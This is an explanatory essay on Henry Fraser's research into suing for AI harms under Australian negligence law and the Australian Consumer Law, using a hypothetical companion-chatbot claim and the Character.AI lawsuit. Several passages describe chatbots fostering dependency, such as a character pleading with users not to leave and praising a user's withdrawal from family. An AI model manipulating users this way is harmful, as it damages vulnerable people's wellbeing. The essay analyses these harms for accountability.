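# Henry Fraser on civil liability for AI harms in Australian tort and consumer law

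## Fraser's work and how an Australian claim for damages is built

Civil liability law lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever is responsible and recover money, called damages. Most injury claims fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. The most important tort for accidents is negligence, which means harming someone to whom one owed a duty of care by failing to take reasonable care. Consumer legislation also allows claims against businesses that mislead customers or sell them unsafe goods.

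Australia has no general statute on compensation for harm caused by AI. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons pointed this out in 2020 and expected courts to fall back on traditional duty-of-care concepts. The federal government's National AI Plan of 2025 also relies on existing, technology-neutral law and reserves new legislation for gaps that emerge, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), although the plan also names uncertainty about liability as the factor slowing responsible adoption. On 10 November 2026, however, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies and a new safety regulator, as The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Later that month the finance news site Called It, in *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), reported a Digital Duty of Care that would let users sue chatbot providers for breaching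 it. Henry Fraser studies how someone injured before that duty takes effect, or by a kind of AI system it does not cover, can build a claim, which still has to come largely from law that predates the technology.

### Fraser and his publications

Fraser is a law lecturer at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and an associate investigator at ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making and its effects on society, which spans several Australian universities. He completed a doctorate at Oxford in 2018 and later held a postdoctoral position at ADM+S. He also practised law for about ten years, in a top-tier firm and in newer kinds of practice, working on intellectual property, privacy and commercial law for technology businesses. He co-founded Treescribe, a contract-automation startup.

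ADM+S's profile *Henry Fraser* gives his research question as how to distribute risk, responsibility and liability fairly across complex digital supply chains. QUT's profile *Dr Henry Fraser* puts it more practically: he wants developers and deployers of automated systems to know their legal responsibilities, and victims to have a route to redress. He also looks for the points where regulation would do most good. His main publications on these questions are, in order:

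- In 2022 Fraser, the AI researcher Aaron Snoswell and the doctoral student Rhyle Simcock presented *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They asked how a litigant can prove a claim when it is hard to find out how or why an AI system produced its output. As Dela Cruz (2022) reported in *ACM FAccT 2022*, they worked through misleading conduct, negligence and product liability for safety defects.
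- Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, asked how far the provider of a high-risk AI system should have to reduce its risks.
- Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, asked which harms the various participants in an AI supply chain can reasonably foresee, and what care each of them can take.
- Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, asked what public interest litigation can do to make automated decision-making accountable in Australia, and interviewed twenty litigators, advocates and scholars about it.
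- Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, asked whether new rules in Australia, California and New York, and OpenAI's own safety measures, deal adequately with companion chatbots, which are conversational programs designed for sustained social interaction, usually through a persistent persona.

The European paper uses an idea from negligence law, which connects it to Fraser's work on Australian lawsuits. The European Commission's draft would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought that unworkable, and drew on negligence law to explain what a standard of reasonableness would involve instead.

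Fraser also writes for general readers, in 2026 mostly about gaps in federal policy. *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) discussed the National AI Plan after the government had scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. The day after Albanese announced the mandatory safeguards, QUT (2026) listed an article in which Fraser warned that Australians may remain unprotected from AI harms that are already widespread and serious.

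Fraser's years in practice probably explain his focus on using existing law. He and Stardust complain that most legal scholarship on automated decisions lists the obstacles in existing law and then calls for regulation, which gives victims nothing to use now. They see a pressing need for work on how to apply the law as it stands.

### What a negligence claimant must prove

Suppose a man in Sydney uses a companion chatbot for months, withdraws from his family, develops a serious psychiatric illness and blames the chatbot. To win a negligence claim, he must establish duty, breach, causation and damage.

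The claimant must first show that the defendant had a legal duty to take care for people in the claimant's position. Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022), in *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?*, trace the modern rule to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case of a woman who found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords decided in 1932 only that a manufacturer could owe such a duty to a consumer who had no contract with him. The parties settled before any trial of the facts, so the article is not strictly correct when it says the court found the manufacturer negligent. The ruling on duty helps the man in Sydney, who may have no contract with most of the companies behind his app. Some relationships, such as doctor and patient, automatically carry a duty. In a new kind of relationship, an Australian court weighs features such as how much control the defendant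 had over the risk and how far the claimant could protect himself.

Breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken. A bad outcome does not establish it. An Australian court examines the conduct of the people and companies around an AI system, because software is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. The court therefore does not have to answer King & Wood Mallesons' question of how anyone could judge whether a machine that reaches conclusions no human would reach is "acting reasonably". Snoswell and colleagues also focus on the conduct of people and companies in their reading of the snail case. They argue that nobody expected the manufacturer to predict or control snails, but he could run a safe bottling process, and an AI developer can likewise test, audit and monitor a system even if it cannot foresee every output.

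Causation links the breach to the harm. Carelessness that made no difference to what happened gives the claimant nothing, however bad it was.

A negligence claim requires damage, meaning harm of a kind that the law compensates. Physical injury and property damage qualify, but distress or loneliness alone does not. A claimant whose only injury is mental must generally show a recognised psychiatric illness. Many of the chatbot harms that worry Fraser and his co-authors, such as emotional dependency or the slow displacement of human relationships, would therefore not support a damages claim unless they led to an illness, an injury or a death.

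The claimant must prove each of the four elements on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. This is a much lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a strong case on one element cannot make up for a weak case on another. If the judge is certain that the app company was careless but thinks the chance that its carelessness caused the illness is no better than even, the man in Sydney loses.

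### Common law, the Civil Liability Acts and the Australian Consumer Law

Negligence is common law, developed by judges case by case, but since 2002 statutes have also governed it. After insurance premiums rose sharply, New South Wales passed its Civil Liability Act 2002 in June of that year. Australian governments then commissioned a review of negligence law under the judge David Ipp, after which New South Wales added general provisions on breach and causation to its Act. The other states enacted similar provisions, and together these statutes are called the Civil Liability Acts, though their names and details vary. Victoria put its version into the Wrongs Act 1958, and the Northern Territory never adopted the general provisions on breach and causation.

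A claimant still sues in the tort of negligence, and the judge still looks mainly to earlier cases to decide whether a duty exists. These Acts supply the tests for breach and causation, and they cap or exclude some kinds of damages. In health care, for example, doctors and hospitals owe patients a duty of care under both common law and civil liability legislation, according to *When machines malpractice* by the law firm Barry Nilsson.

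The statutes also limit when a defendant owes a duty of care in relation to mental harm. In New South Wales a defendant owes no duty to avoid causing such harm unless the defendant ought to have foreseen that a person of normal fortitude might, in the circumstances, suffer a recognised psychiatric illness. The court may, however, take into account what the defendant knew or ought to have known about the particular claimant. That qualification could matter a great deal for companion apps. Fraser observed in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* that companies have more than once marketed these apps directly to people with mental ill-health. He was making a general argument about foreseeable harm and did not discuss the New South Wales provision, but a claimant would need this kind of fact under it.

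The Australian Consumer Law (ACL) is a single national statute, set out in a schedule to the federal Competition and Consumer Act 2010. Liability under it comes from breaking a statutory rule or supplying goods that fall below a statutory standard, so the claimant does not have to establish a duty of care. For misleading conduct or a safety defect, the claimant also does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Goods have a safety defect if they are not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. But the claim must fit the statute's categories, for example by showing that the thing that caused the injury counts as "goods".

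Who may sue also differs. No public body enforces the law of negligence, so the injured person sues, or the family does after a death. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) and the state and territory consumer agencies enforce the ACL, and can ask a court for penalties and injunctions. Private claimants can also sue under the ACL for their own losses, and in some cases the regulator can claim compensation on their behalf. Public enforcement does not necessarily compensate anyone. In a case brought by the ACCC, the Federal Court in 2022 imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million on the hotel-booking company Trivago for misleading claims about room rates. Such penalties go to the Commonwealth, not to customers.

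The routes overlap, and a claimant can plead negligence and an ACL claim in the same proceeding. But federal law generally bars damages for death or personal injury in claims based on misleading conduct, so the man in Sydney could not recover for his illness by proving only that the app's advertising was false. Under the older law he would have to rely on negligence, the provisions on safety defects or the consumer guarantees, which are the basic quality standards that the ACL applies to goods and services. Fraser names negligence, breach of contract and the consumer guarantees as promising grounds for Australian lawsuits over thoughtlessly designed AI systems.

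How a court would apply any of this to a chatbot is still largely guesswork. Fraser and Stardust wrote in 2025 that litigation had not yet significantly clarified the law on automated decision-making in Australia.

### The AI value chain, and why everyone in it can deny fault

The man in Sydney may face several defendants, not just the one assumed so far, because an AI product usually has many makers. The AI value chain consists of the developers, suppliers, integrators, deployers and users who each shape how an AI system behaves. The work runs from defining the problem and collecting data, through training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), to testing and deployment. Some developers do all of it in-house, but different organisations often share it, as the Ada Lovelace Institute explained in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023).

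His app might have come about like this. A developer trains a large language model, a general-purpose system that generates text, on an enormous body of writing. A distribution platform such as Hugging Face, or the marketplace of a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, offers the model to other businesses. A small app company retrains it on intimate conversation and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every reply, so that the model plays an affectionate character who remembers personal details. Fraser and colleagues say companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Nomi are built by retraining and prompting language models in this way. The company then advertises the app and decides who may use it. The user picks a persona or writes his own. Fraser mentions "possessive girlfriend" among the characters such apps offer, and says users had few restrictions on devising others.

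When the man sues, each company has a defence with some truth in it. The developer made a general tool, had no dealings with him and could not anticipate how every customer's customers would use it. The platform only hosted files. The app company did not build the model, cannot see why it writes what it does, and may have tested the character before release without finding anything alarming. All three can argue that the user chose the persona and kept coming back. The developer and the platform therefore contest duty, the app company contests breach, and all three contest causation.

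Fraser accepts the technical premise of these answers. Outputs emerge from the interaction of training data, model parameters, integration tools, third-party services, users and their surroundings, and nobody controls them the way a car manufacturer controls an airbag. He writes that it is impossible to remove every harmful output in advance or to trace an accident back to a discrete technical cause. But he rejects the inference that the harm was nobody's fault. He and Suzor draw on system safety, an engineering approach that traces accidents to the whole arrangement of technology, people and organisations, much of which somebody chose.

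The supply chain is sometimes shorter. Fraser and colleagues note that many of the most dramatic incidents have involved general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than specialised companion apps. In those cases one company trains the model and runs the service, so it can blame only the user. In longer chains, platforms that distribute models can less easily argue than before that they only hosted the files, because an Australian online safety code already requires them to enforce terms under which their customers must comply with Australian law. But the eSafety Commissioner enforces the code, and a breach would not by itself prove negligence.

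When defendants blame one another, a claimant who has been injured is better placed than one who has lost money. For personal injury, any defendant whose negligence contributed to the same harm is generally liable for all of it and must pursue the others for their shares, so the claimant needs to succeed against only one. If he had instead lost money, for example by following a faulty financial chatbot's advice, the New South Wales Act would normally limit each careless defendant's liability to its own share of the loss. He would then have to identify and sue every company at fault, and would bear the share of any that had gone out of business.

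Either way, the claimant has to identify fault, which means naming a particular company and what it should have done differently. Fraser's work with Suzor is about that difficulty, and his 2022 paper with Snoswell and Simcock is about the difficulty of proof. A claimant may correctly suspect that the app company tuned its character to discourage people from leaving, and still have no evidence of it. The companies he is suing hold the system prompt, the test results and any internal warnings, and even their own engineers may not know why the model produced a given sentence.

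## Negligence: foreseeability, reasonable care and causation

Michael Duffy, a law academic at Monash University, warns in Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* that the unpredictability of AI could make negligence harder to prove. A claimant must show reasonable foreseeability, which means that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of that kind of harm, and that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. AI systems have "emergent" behaviour, which their creators often cannot predict. A company could therefore argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the damage, or that the system's unexpected actions broke the chain of causation between its conduct and the injury. Duffy thinks both defences might work, though he allows that judge-made law may prove adaptable enough.

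Snoswell and colleagues read the snail case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, as answering the first defence, because it depends on the manufacturer's bottling process and not on the snail. The pleadings suit the analogy well, since Mrs Donoghue alleged that the manufacturer should have had a system of work that kept snails out of his bottles and an efficient system for inspecting the bottles before he filled them. But an inspector who finds a snail knows that it should not be there, whereas the same chatbot reply may be harmless to one person and disastrous for another. Even an AI developer that tests and audits extensively therefore needs some account of what to look for.

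### The hazard as a set of conditions

In *Locating fault for AI harms*, Fraser and the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor treat the hazard as a set of social and technical conditions. The risk factors they name are what the system's design allows people to do with it, the context of use, and how the organisations behind it arrange their work. If the hazard were instead an aberrant output with its own technical cause, a court would have to ask who could have foreseen that output, and usually nobody could have.

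The idea comes from system safety, where engineers define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the hazard was a ship leaving port with its bow doors open. People could recognise that hazard without predicting when water would come in. The causes included a sleeping crewman and a company that had turned down its captains' requests for warning lights on the bridge.

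Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted one of the field's methods, System Theoretic Process Analysis, to AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could produce them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify which control actions (or missing ones) would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. Rismani and her co-authors tried this on three cases, using linear regression, reinforcement learning and a transformer (the design behind today's language models), and covered the development process as well as the running system. Because such a method exists, a company that never looked for hazards of this kind will find it harder to say that it could not have known of them, although the method's existence does not prove that a reasonable company would use it.

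Fraser and Suzor treat the hazard as a set of conditions, so they can ask which conditions each participant in the AI value chain could reasonably foresee and what kinds of care each could take. The claimant can then argue causation by showing that the harm would not have happened if a company had taken precautions against the condition it controlled. Fraser and Suzor illustrate the theory with case studies of AI harms and near misses, and claim only that it reduces the difficulties of applying negligence to AI.

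In his own article on existing legal frameworks, Fraser applies this way of thinking to companion chatbots. Besides the targeted marketing and the toxic personas, he notes that computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people attribute personality and feeling to even very crude conversational programs, and grow attached to them. Given this, he thinks "a moment's reflection" is enough to reveal the risks of manipulation, dependency, emotional abuse and incitement to self-harm. A company could foresee these risks without being able to predict the chatbot's specific replies.

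The entries below illustrate how the analysis might apply to the app that the man in Sydney used. They do not come from Fraser and Suzor.

| Participant | Condition it could foresee | Precaution it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Some customers will build intimate characters on a general-purpose model | Test the model in long emotional role play; set terms for such uses and enforce them |
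| Hosting platform | Some of the models it distributes are tuned for companionship, with few safeguards | Act on complaints; remove models that breach its terms |
| App company | Advertising aimed at lonely or ill people will attract users likely to become dependent | Change the advertising; restrict personas; respond to signs of distress |

### The Character.AI lawsuit

The best-known claim over a companion chatbot is an American lawsuit, which Fraser (2024) recounts in *Deaths linked to chatbots*. The lawsuit alleged that Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, became deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, withdrew from family and friends, got into trouble at school and took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed transcripts of intimate and often highly sexual conversations, some of which touched on suicide. Beyond the conversations, Fraser draws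 attention to an interface that imitates text messages from a person, marketing that promises to "empower" people, and a menu of ready-made characters, some of them troubling.

Garcia's claims were similar. Fraser notes with approval that they focused on human choices: a failure to warn, negligent marketing and negligent provision of mental health services. In May 2025 the judge, who at that stage had to assume that the alleged facts were true, allowed most of the claims to proceed. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, cites the ruling as a sign that American courts may be growing more willing to treat AI systems as products.

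Garcia, Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the claims never reached a jury. The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reported that none of the lawsuits it covered against AI companies had yet gone to trial. A settlement sets no precedent, and even a US judgment would not have bound an Australian court.

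### How broadly a court may describe the risk

Australian judges have long held that a defendant need not have foreseen the exact accident. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), a careless driver caused a crash, a doctor stopped to help, and another car killed the doctor. The High Court held that it was enough that the first driver could have foreseen injury of that general kind to someone who came to help.

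*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) makes the same point about AI with an American case from 1949. A company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran from a machine to the heater, caught fire and ran back, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have predicted what the rat would do, just as it can be hard to predict what an erratic language model will do. The company was still liable, because any reasonable person could see that using gasoline near an open flame was dangerous.

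Describing harm too broadly risks making everything foreseeable, since anyone who reads the news can foresee that chatbots sometimes hurt people. Abungu, writing about American law and AI agents that work with little or no human oversight, accepts a broad description when a court is deciding whether a developer owed a duty. On this view, the court should treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuit of aims that conflict with human intentions). Developers chose opaque, autonomous designs because these perform better, so Abungu thinks they should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability.

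In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list and the patient dies. To establish a duty of care, the family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted this particular error. The developer could still defend itself later by showing that it took reasonable care or that the specific harm was not a foreseeable consequence of what it did.

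Abungu mainly wants to stop judges in some American states from dismissing claims on detailed foreseeability grounds before a jury hears them. The reform would change less in Australia, where judges already consider foreseeability at the duty stage in fairly general terms. The argument about design choices applies more readily in Australia, but it is weak for chatbots. Abungu's list of more transparent alternatives includes decision trees and rule-based systems, but neither could hold the conversations that people want from a companion app, so the only real alternative to an opaque model may be not to offer the product.

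Describing the risk broadly can also weaken the claimant's case. In *Roads and Traffic Authority v Dederer* (2007), where a teenager had dived from a bridge into shallow water, the High Court insisted on identifying the risk accurately before asking what a reasonable defendant would have done about it. Hardly any precaution short of closing the service would address the risk that "chatbots can hurt people", but a company could take several precautions against the risk that people with depression will come to depend on a character that begs them not to leave. So Fraser and Suzor's approach need not make everything foreseeable, provided that the claimant describes the conditions specifically enough to show what the company should have changed. Judges will have to decide how specific that description must be, and many cases will probably depend on their answer.

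Fraser's approach still offers little to someone whose injury did not arise from a condition that a careful company would have noticed. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues that AI makes strange mistakes that nobody could foresee, and that this "foreseeability gap" causes many of the hard problems in applying tort law to AI. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to track the provenance of their workflows. If Fraser is right that nobody can trace an accident to a discrete technical cause, this proposal would be hardest to apply to the strange errors that prompted it.

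### What counts as reasonable care

Section 5B of the New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002 sets out the test for breach. A defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution only if it knew or ought to have known of the risk, the risk was "not insignificant", and a reasonable person in its position would have taken the precaution. Foreseeability is easy to establish, because at common law a risk was foreseeable unless it was far-fetched or fanciful, and "not insignificant" is only a slightly higher threshold.

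Most of the argument is about the precaution. The court must consider how probable the harm was without it, how serious the harm was likely to be, how burdensome the precaution was, and the social utility of the activity that created the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino identify the same four factors in the common law. Judges rarely put numbers on them, and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion between the risk and the effort spent on reducing it. Social utility matters because, for example, a speed limit of 5 km per hour would save lives but make cars nearly useless.

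Section 5C adds two rules that favour AI companies. First, the burden of taking a precaution includes the burden of guarding against similar risks, so a court considering one dangerous persona may have to consider the burden of checking thousands of personas. Second, a company does not admit liability by making its product safer after an injury.

The European Commission's draft AI Act was stricter, since its "as far as possible" rule for high-risk systems did not mention cost. When the Commission read the same phrase narrowly for medical devices, certifiers no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cited this history and expected the same trouble with AI, because a developer can always add one more safeguard.

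One option they favoured was "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider may skip only those measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This standard favours safety more than section 5B, which gives no fixed weights to its factors. They also observed that weighing benefits can count against a product, since a system may be unacceptable even after its provider has done everything possible to make it safe. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 requires providers to reduce risk as far as "technically feasible", which is close to the Parliament's draft wording. Providers must follow the European rule before they sell a system, while an Australian judge applies section 5B after somebody has been hurt.

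### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

Section 5D divides causation into two parts. Factual causation requires that the negligence was a necessary condition of the harm. The court must then decide whether it is appropriate for the defendant's liability to extend to that harm, and why.

*Adeels Palace v Moubarak* (2009) shows how hard it can be to prove factual causation. A man left a New Year's Eve party at a Sydney restaurant after a fight, came back with a gun and shot two people. The victims argued that the restaurant should have had more security. The High Court ruled against them because the evidence did not show that more guards would probably have stopped him.

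Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, gives the best reply to Duffy's broken chain argument. Writing mainly about European law, Kim argues that AI systems mediate harm rather than inflict it by themselves, and that human control over the result has been dispersed among many people but has not vanished. When a brick falls on a pedestrian, the explanation may include gravity, bad engineering and the route the pedestrian took, and courts are used to sorting out such causes.

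Part of Kim's case is that machine learning is deterministic, in the sense that identical inputs under identical conditions give identical outputs. This shows that outputs have causes, but not that anyone could have foreseen them. Software's lack of a will of its own is more useful to an Australian claimant, because the intervening events that break a chain of causation are typically free and deliberate human acts or sheer coincidences. A chatbot's reply is hard to fit into either group, since the company supplied the chatbot to produce replies.

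Kim also describes two ways of handling uncertain causation. Under one, the defendant pays in full if it more likely than not caused the loss, and otherwise pays nothing. Under the other, it pays in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the loss. Proportional damages would suit AI cases, where the evidence may never establish the cause, but Australian law is unlikely to offer them for personal injury. In *Tabet v Gett* (2010) the High Court refused to compensate a child for losing a chance of a better medical outcome.

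### An illustration: the Sydney claim from duty to causation

To see how the tests work together, suppose the app company advertised to people "too anxious to date" and offered a jealous character that pleads with users who try to log off. The company's records showed that some users talked to the character for eight hours a day. When the man told the character that he had stopped seeing his sister, it congratulated him.

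A court would have to decide, as a new question, whether such a company owes its users a duty of care. The company controls the design and can see how people use the product, while a dependent user becomes steadily less able to protect himself. The advertising helps him with the special rule on mental harm, because it suggests that the company knew whom it was attracting. The company would reply that adults may choose their own entertainment, and that the law seldom makes one person responsible for another's choices. That reply would be weaker because the company designed the character to influence the user's choice.

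To prove breach, he should focus on the chatbot's pleading. The records showed that dependency was a fairly probable risk, and psychiatric illness is serious. The company could have switched the pleading off cheaply, apart from any lost revenue, and lonely people could still have talked to the chatbot. He would fail if he argued that the company should have excluded every unhappy user, because that would be hard to do and would take the service away from people it may help. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that chatbot companies are morally responsible for harm even though they cannot perfectly control outputs, because they keep some control after release and can monitor use. Moral responsibility is not legal liability, but both facts would help to show what a reasonable company could have done. The claim against the model developer is weaker, since its precautions were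 more general and it never saw his conversations.

He is most likely to lose on causation. He must show that without the pleading he would probably have avoided the illness. The company will say that he was isolated before he downloaded the app, and that he would otherwise have used a competitor's app. Under section 5D, the court must decide what he himself would have done, not what a typical user would have done. But the section also bars his own later statements on the point unless they go against his interest, so he cannot testify that he would have logged off. He needs chat logs, medical evidence and perhaps data on how other users behaved when the company changed the feature.

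His own conduct is also relevant, because he chose the character and kept coming back. Kim distinguishes products that act on a prediction automatically, such as self-driving cars, from those that leave the user to decide whether to act on it. With the second kind, the decision falls within the victim's "own sphere". A companion chatbot seems to belong there, but Kim also notes evidence that people trust machines more when they seem human, and asks whether the "reasonable" user is trusting or sceptical. It would be odd to expect users to be sceptical of an app whose whole appeal is a convincing personality.

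If the man had harmed himself, the company would argue that his free act broke the chain of causation. Australian courts do not accept that argument automatically. In *Haber v Walker* (1963), the Supreme Court of Victoria held a negligent driver responsible for the death of a man who took his own life after the crash left him severely depressed, because his illness meant the act was not truly voluntary. A claimant who was depressed before he opened the app would have a harder case, and would have to show that the chatbot made his depression worse. Even if he proves causation, the court can reduce his damages for contributory negligence, meaning his failure to take reasonable care of himself.

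Fraser and Suzor's theory helps less with causation than with foreseeability or breach. A good account of the conditions can explain why the app was likely to harm some of its users, but section 5D requires proof that a particular precaution would have prevented the harm to this user. Most of the records that might prove this are on the company's servers.

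## Consumer law claims and proof of what an opaque system did

A claimant who cannot prove the app company was careless may still have a claim under the ACL if he can prove that a business misled people, that a product or service fell below a guaranteed standard, or that goods were unsafe. Whom he can sue and what losses he can recover depend on which of these he can prove.

### Misleading conduct

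Section 18 prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. A claimant must show that the conduct was misleading or likely to mislead, and that it caused them loss. The defendant is usually whoever made the false claim, even if another company built the AI system.

A business can break this rule even if it acts honestly and reasonably, according to Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), the federal government's main study of the subject. Some people consulted for the review thought this was harsh on small firms because AI systems sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false statements. Treasury declined to relax the rule. It suggested that a small business whose off-the-shelf chatbot misled customers would be liable to them, but might recover money from the supplier.

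A business can also mislead customers by staying silent, but only about facts they could reasonably expect it to disclose, and they cannot reasonably expect it to disclose what it does not know. A company that never studied whether its app makes users dependent is therefore less exposed to liability for silence than one that studied the question and kept quiet. The company that did no study would lose that advantage if it advertised the app as safe.

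Section 18 would not help the man in Sydney much, because he could not use it to recover damages for personal injury. He might recover his subscription fees if false advertising had persuaded him to pay them.

### Consumer guarantees

Goods must be of acceptable quality, which includes being safe and free from defects. Businesses must provide services with due care and skill, so a claimant who relies on that guarantee must still show that the business was careless. Both goods and services must be fit for any purpose that the customer made known.

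The customer normally claims against the supplier and can seek a repair, replacement or refund, as well as compensation for further loss. If the manufacturer was at fault, it must reimburse the supplier. Treasury notes that customers need only show that a product malfunctioned, not why. But anyone seeking damages must still prove that the malfunction caused the loss.

The guarantees can also cover some distress that negligence law does not compensate. In *Moore v Scenic Tours* (2020), the High Court allowed damages for disappointment to a passenger whose luxury river cruise had largely become a bus trip. The same reasoning might apply to a companion app sold for comfort and pleasure. But users of free apps may have trouble relying on the guarantees for goods, because the ACL defines acquiring goods in terms of purchase, exchange, lease or hire.

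### Safety defects

Part 3-5 of the ACL makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by unsafe goods. The claimant must prove that the manufacturer supplied the goods in trade or commerce, that the goods had a safety defect, and that the defect caused the claimant's injury. The claimant need not have bought the goods, and dependants can claim for their own losses after an injury or death. *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) justifies not requiring fault on economic grounds, because manufacturers know more about the risks than consumers do and can spread the cost of injuries across all buyers through the price.

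The court judges the goods, not the manufacturer's conduct. An injury alone does not prove a defect, because people are not entitled to expect goods to be free of all risk. The court considers the marketing, the instructions and warnings, what people might reasonably do with the goods, and when the manufacturer supplied them. If a company advertises its app to people with anxiety, the public can presumably expect the app to be reasonably safe for them.

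Even a strong claim about a dangerous product can fail if the claimant can't prove causation. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v Peterson* (2011), the evidence suggested that the arthritis drug Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack. A man who had a heart attack after taking it still lost, because his age and other risk factors might have caused the attack without the drug. The man in Sydney would face the same difficulty because he was isolated before he downloaded the app.

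The ACL gives a claimant a wider choice of whom to sue. "Manufacturer" includes a company that puts its own brand on the goods, and the importer if the maker has no place of business in Australia. A claimant who cannot identify the manufacturer can ask the supplier, which becomes liable as the manufacturer if it does not answer within 30 days. Nguyen thinks AI developers would probably count as producers or assemblers.

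He would also have to show that the chatbot counts as "goods". The ACL's definition includes computer software, and in *ACCC v Valve* (2016) the Federal Court applied it to downloaded video games. Nguyen considers the position relatively settled and treats AI systems as a kind of software. Treasury is less sure, because many products combine software with services. It thinks a security system with online video storage would probably count as goods, but that each case depends on the transaction.

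Nguyen's example is a navigation system that a driver downloads. A companion chatbot, however, usually runs on the company's servers, and the user downloads only a small program to access it. If a court decided that the company was supplying a service rather than goods, the man would have no claim under Part 3-5. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive partly addresses this problem by covering digital services that a product needs to perform its functions. Nguyen recommends a similar change in Australia.

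### The state-of-the-art defence and its alternatives

Under the state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it supplied the goods, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Some respondents to Treasury's review feared that an AI developer could always use this defence, since no developer can predict every output. Treasury answered that a developer's own ignorance is not enough, because the developer must show that nobody could have found the defect.

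As with foreseeability in negligence, much depends on how broadly the claimant describes the problem. If the claimant describes the defect as the character's tendency to plead with users who try to leave, rather than as one particular sentence, a few hours of testing would probably have revealed it. Engineers may be able to discover that a model behaves in a certain way even if they can't explain why.

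In the Australian case *Graham Barclay Oysters v Ryan* (2000), people had caught hepatitis A from contaminated oysters. The defence succeeded because the only available test for the virus would have destroyed the oyster. A chatbot developer would have a harder time making this argument, because it can run thousands of test conversations without using up the product.

Two other defences may matter as much. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods, a test that is hard to apply to software that changes with every update. If the app company added the pleading after the man had downloaded the app, it might claim this defence. He would reply that the update was itself a new supply. Treasury accepts that the defence may need amending where manufacturers keep control of their products after sale. The maker of a component also has a defence if the defect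 is attributable only to the design of the finished product. A model developer could use it by arguing that the defect came from the app company's system prompt.

### Treasury's review and Nguyen's objections

Treasury found the ACL "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI. It suggested clarifying the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer", and rejected a new legal category for digital products. Consumer advocates had told Treasury that products need ongoing software updates to stay fit for purpose, and some submitters asked for an express right to compensation for psychological harm from unsafe AI.

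Treasury replied that Part 3-5 might already cover some mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness, although no court had yet applied it to any psychological harm. New guarantees for software in general were outside the review's scope.

The review also left the problem of proof largely unsolved, so Treasury's favourable finding is better evidence about the ACL's rules than about how easily an injured person could use them. Treasury acknowledged that consumers may find it very hard to get evidence about how an AI system works, but called detailed consideration of the burden of proof "beyond the scope". It also saw too little evidence to justify presuming causation in some AI cases, as a proposed EU directive would have done. The European Commission had announced months earlier that it would withdraw that proposal, though the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive contains presumptions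 of its own.

Nguyen thinks the rules themselves need significant reform, above all the test for a safety defect. Most defects in AI systems are design defects, which affect every copy. Consumers may have no clear idea how safe a complex system ought to be, and hype may lead them to expect too much. But once a danger is well known, a court may decide that users accepted it. A study Nguyen cites found self-driving cars about five times as likely as human-driven ones to have an accident at dawn or dusk. A manufacturer might reduce its liability by making that risk common knowledge, without fixing the cars.

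Australian courts have made the test more concrete by looking at technical standards. In *Bamber v Hartman Pacific* (2018), a ladder's failure to meet the relevant Australian Standard was strong evidence of a defect. Many AI products have no comparable standard, so Nguyen wants courts to consider the American risk-utility test. Under that test, courts compare a product with a feasible alternative design and decide whether the alternative's safety benefits would have outweighed its costs.

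The proposed test would give judges a clearer method, but it could make the claimant's task harder. It resembles the weighing of risk and precaution in negligence, and a claimant who must propose a safer design for a language model needs expert help and probably inside information. Under the present test, the claimant can concentrate on what the app did to people.

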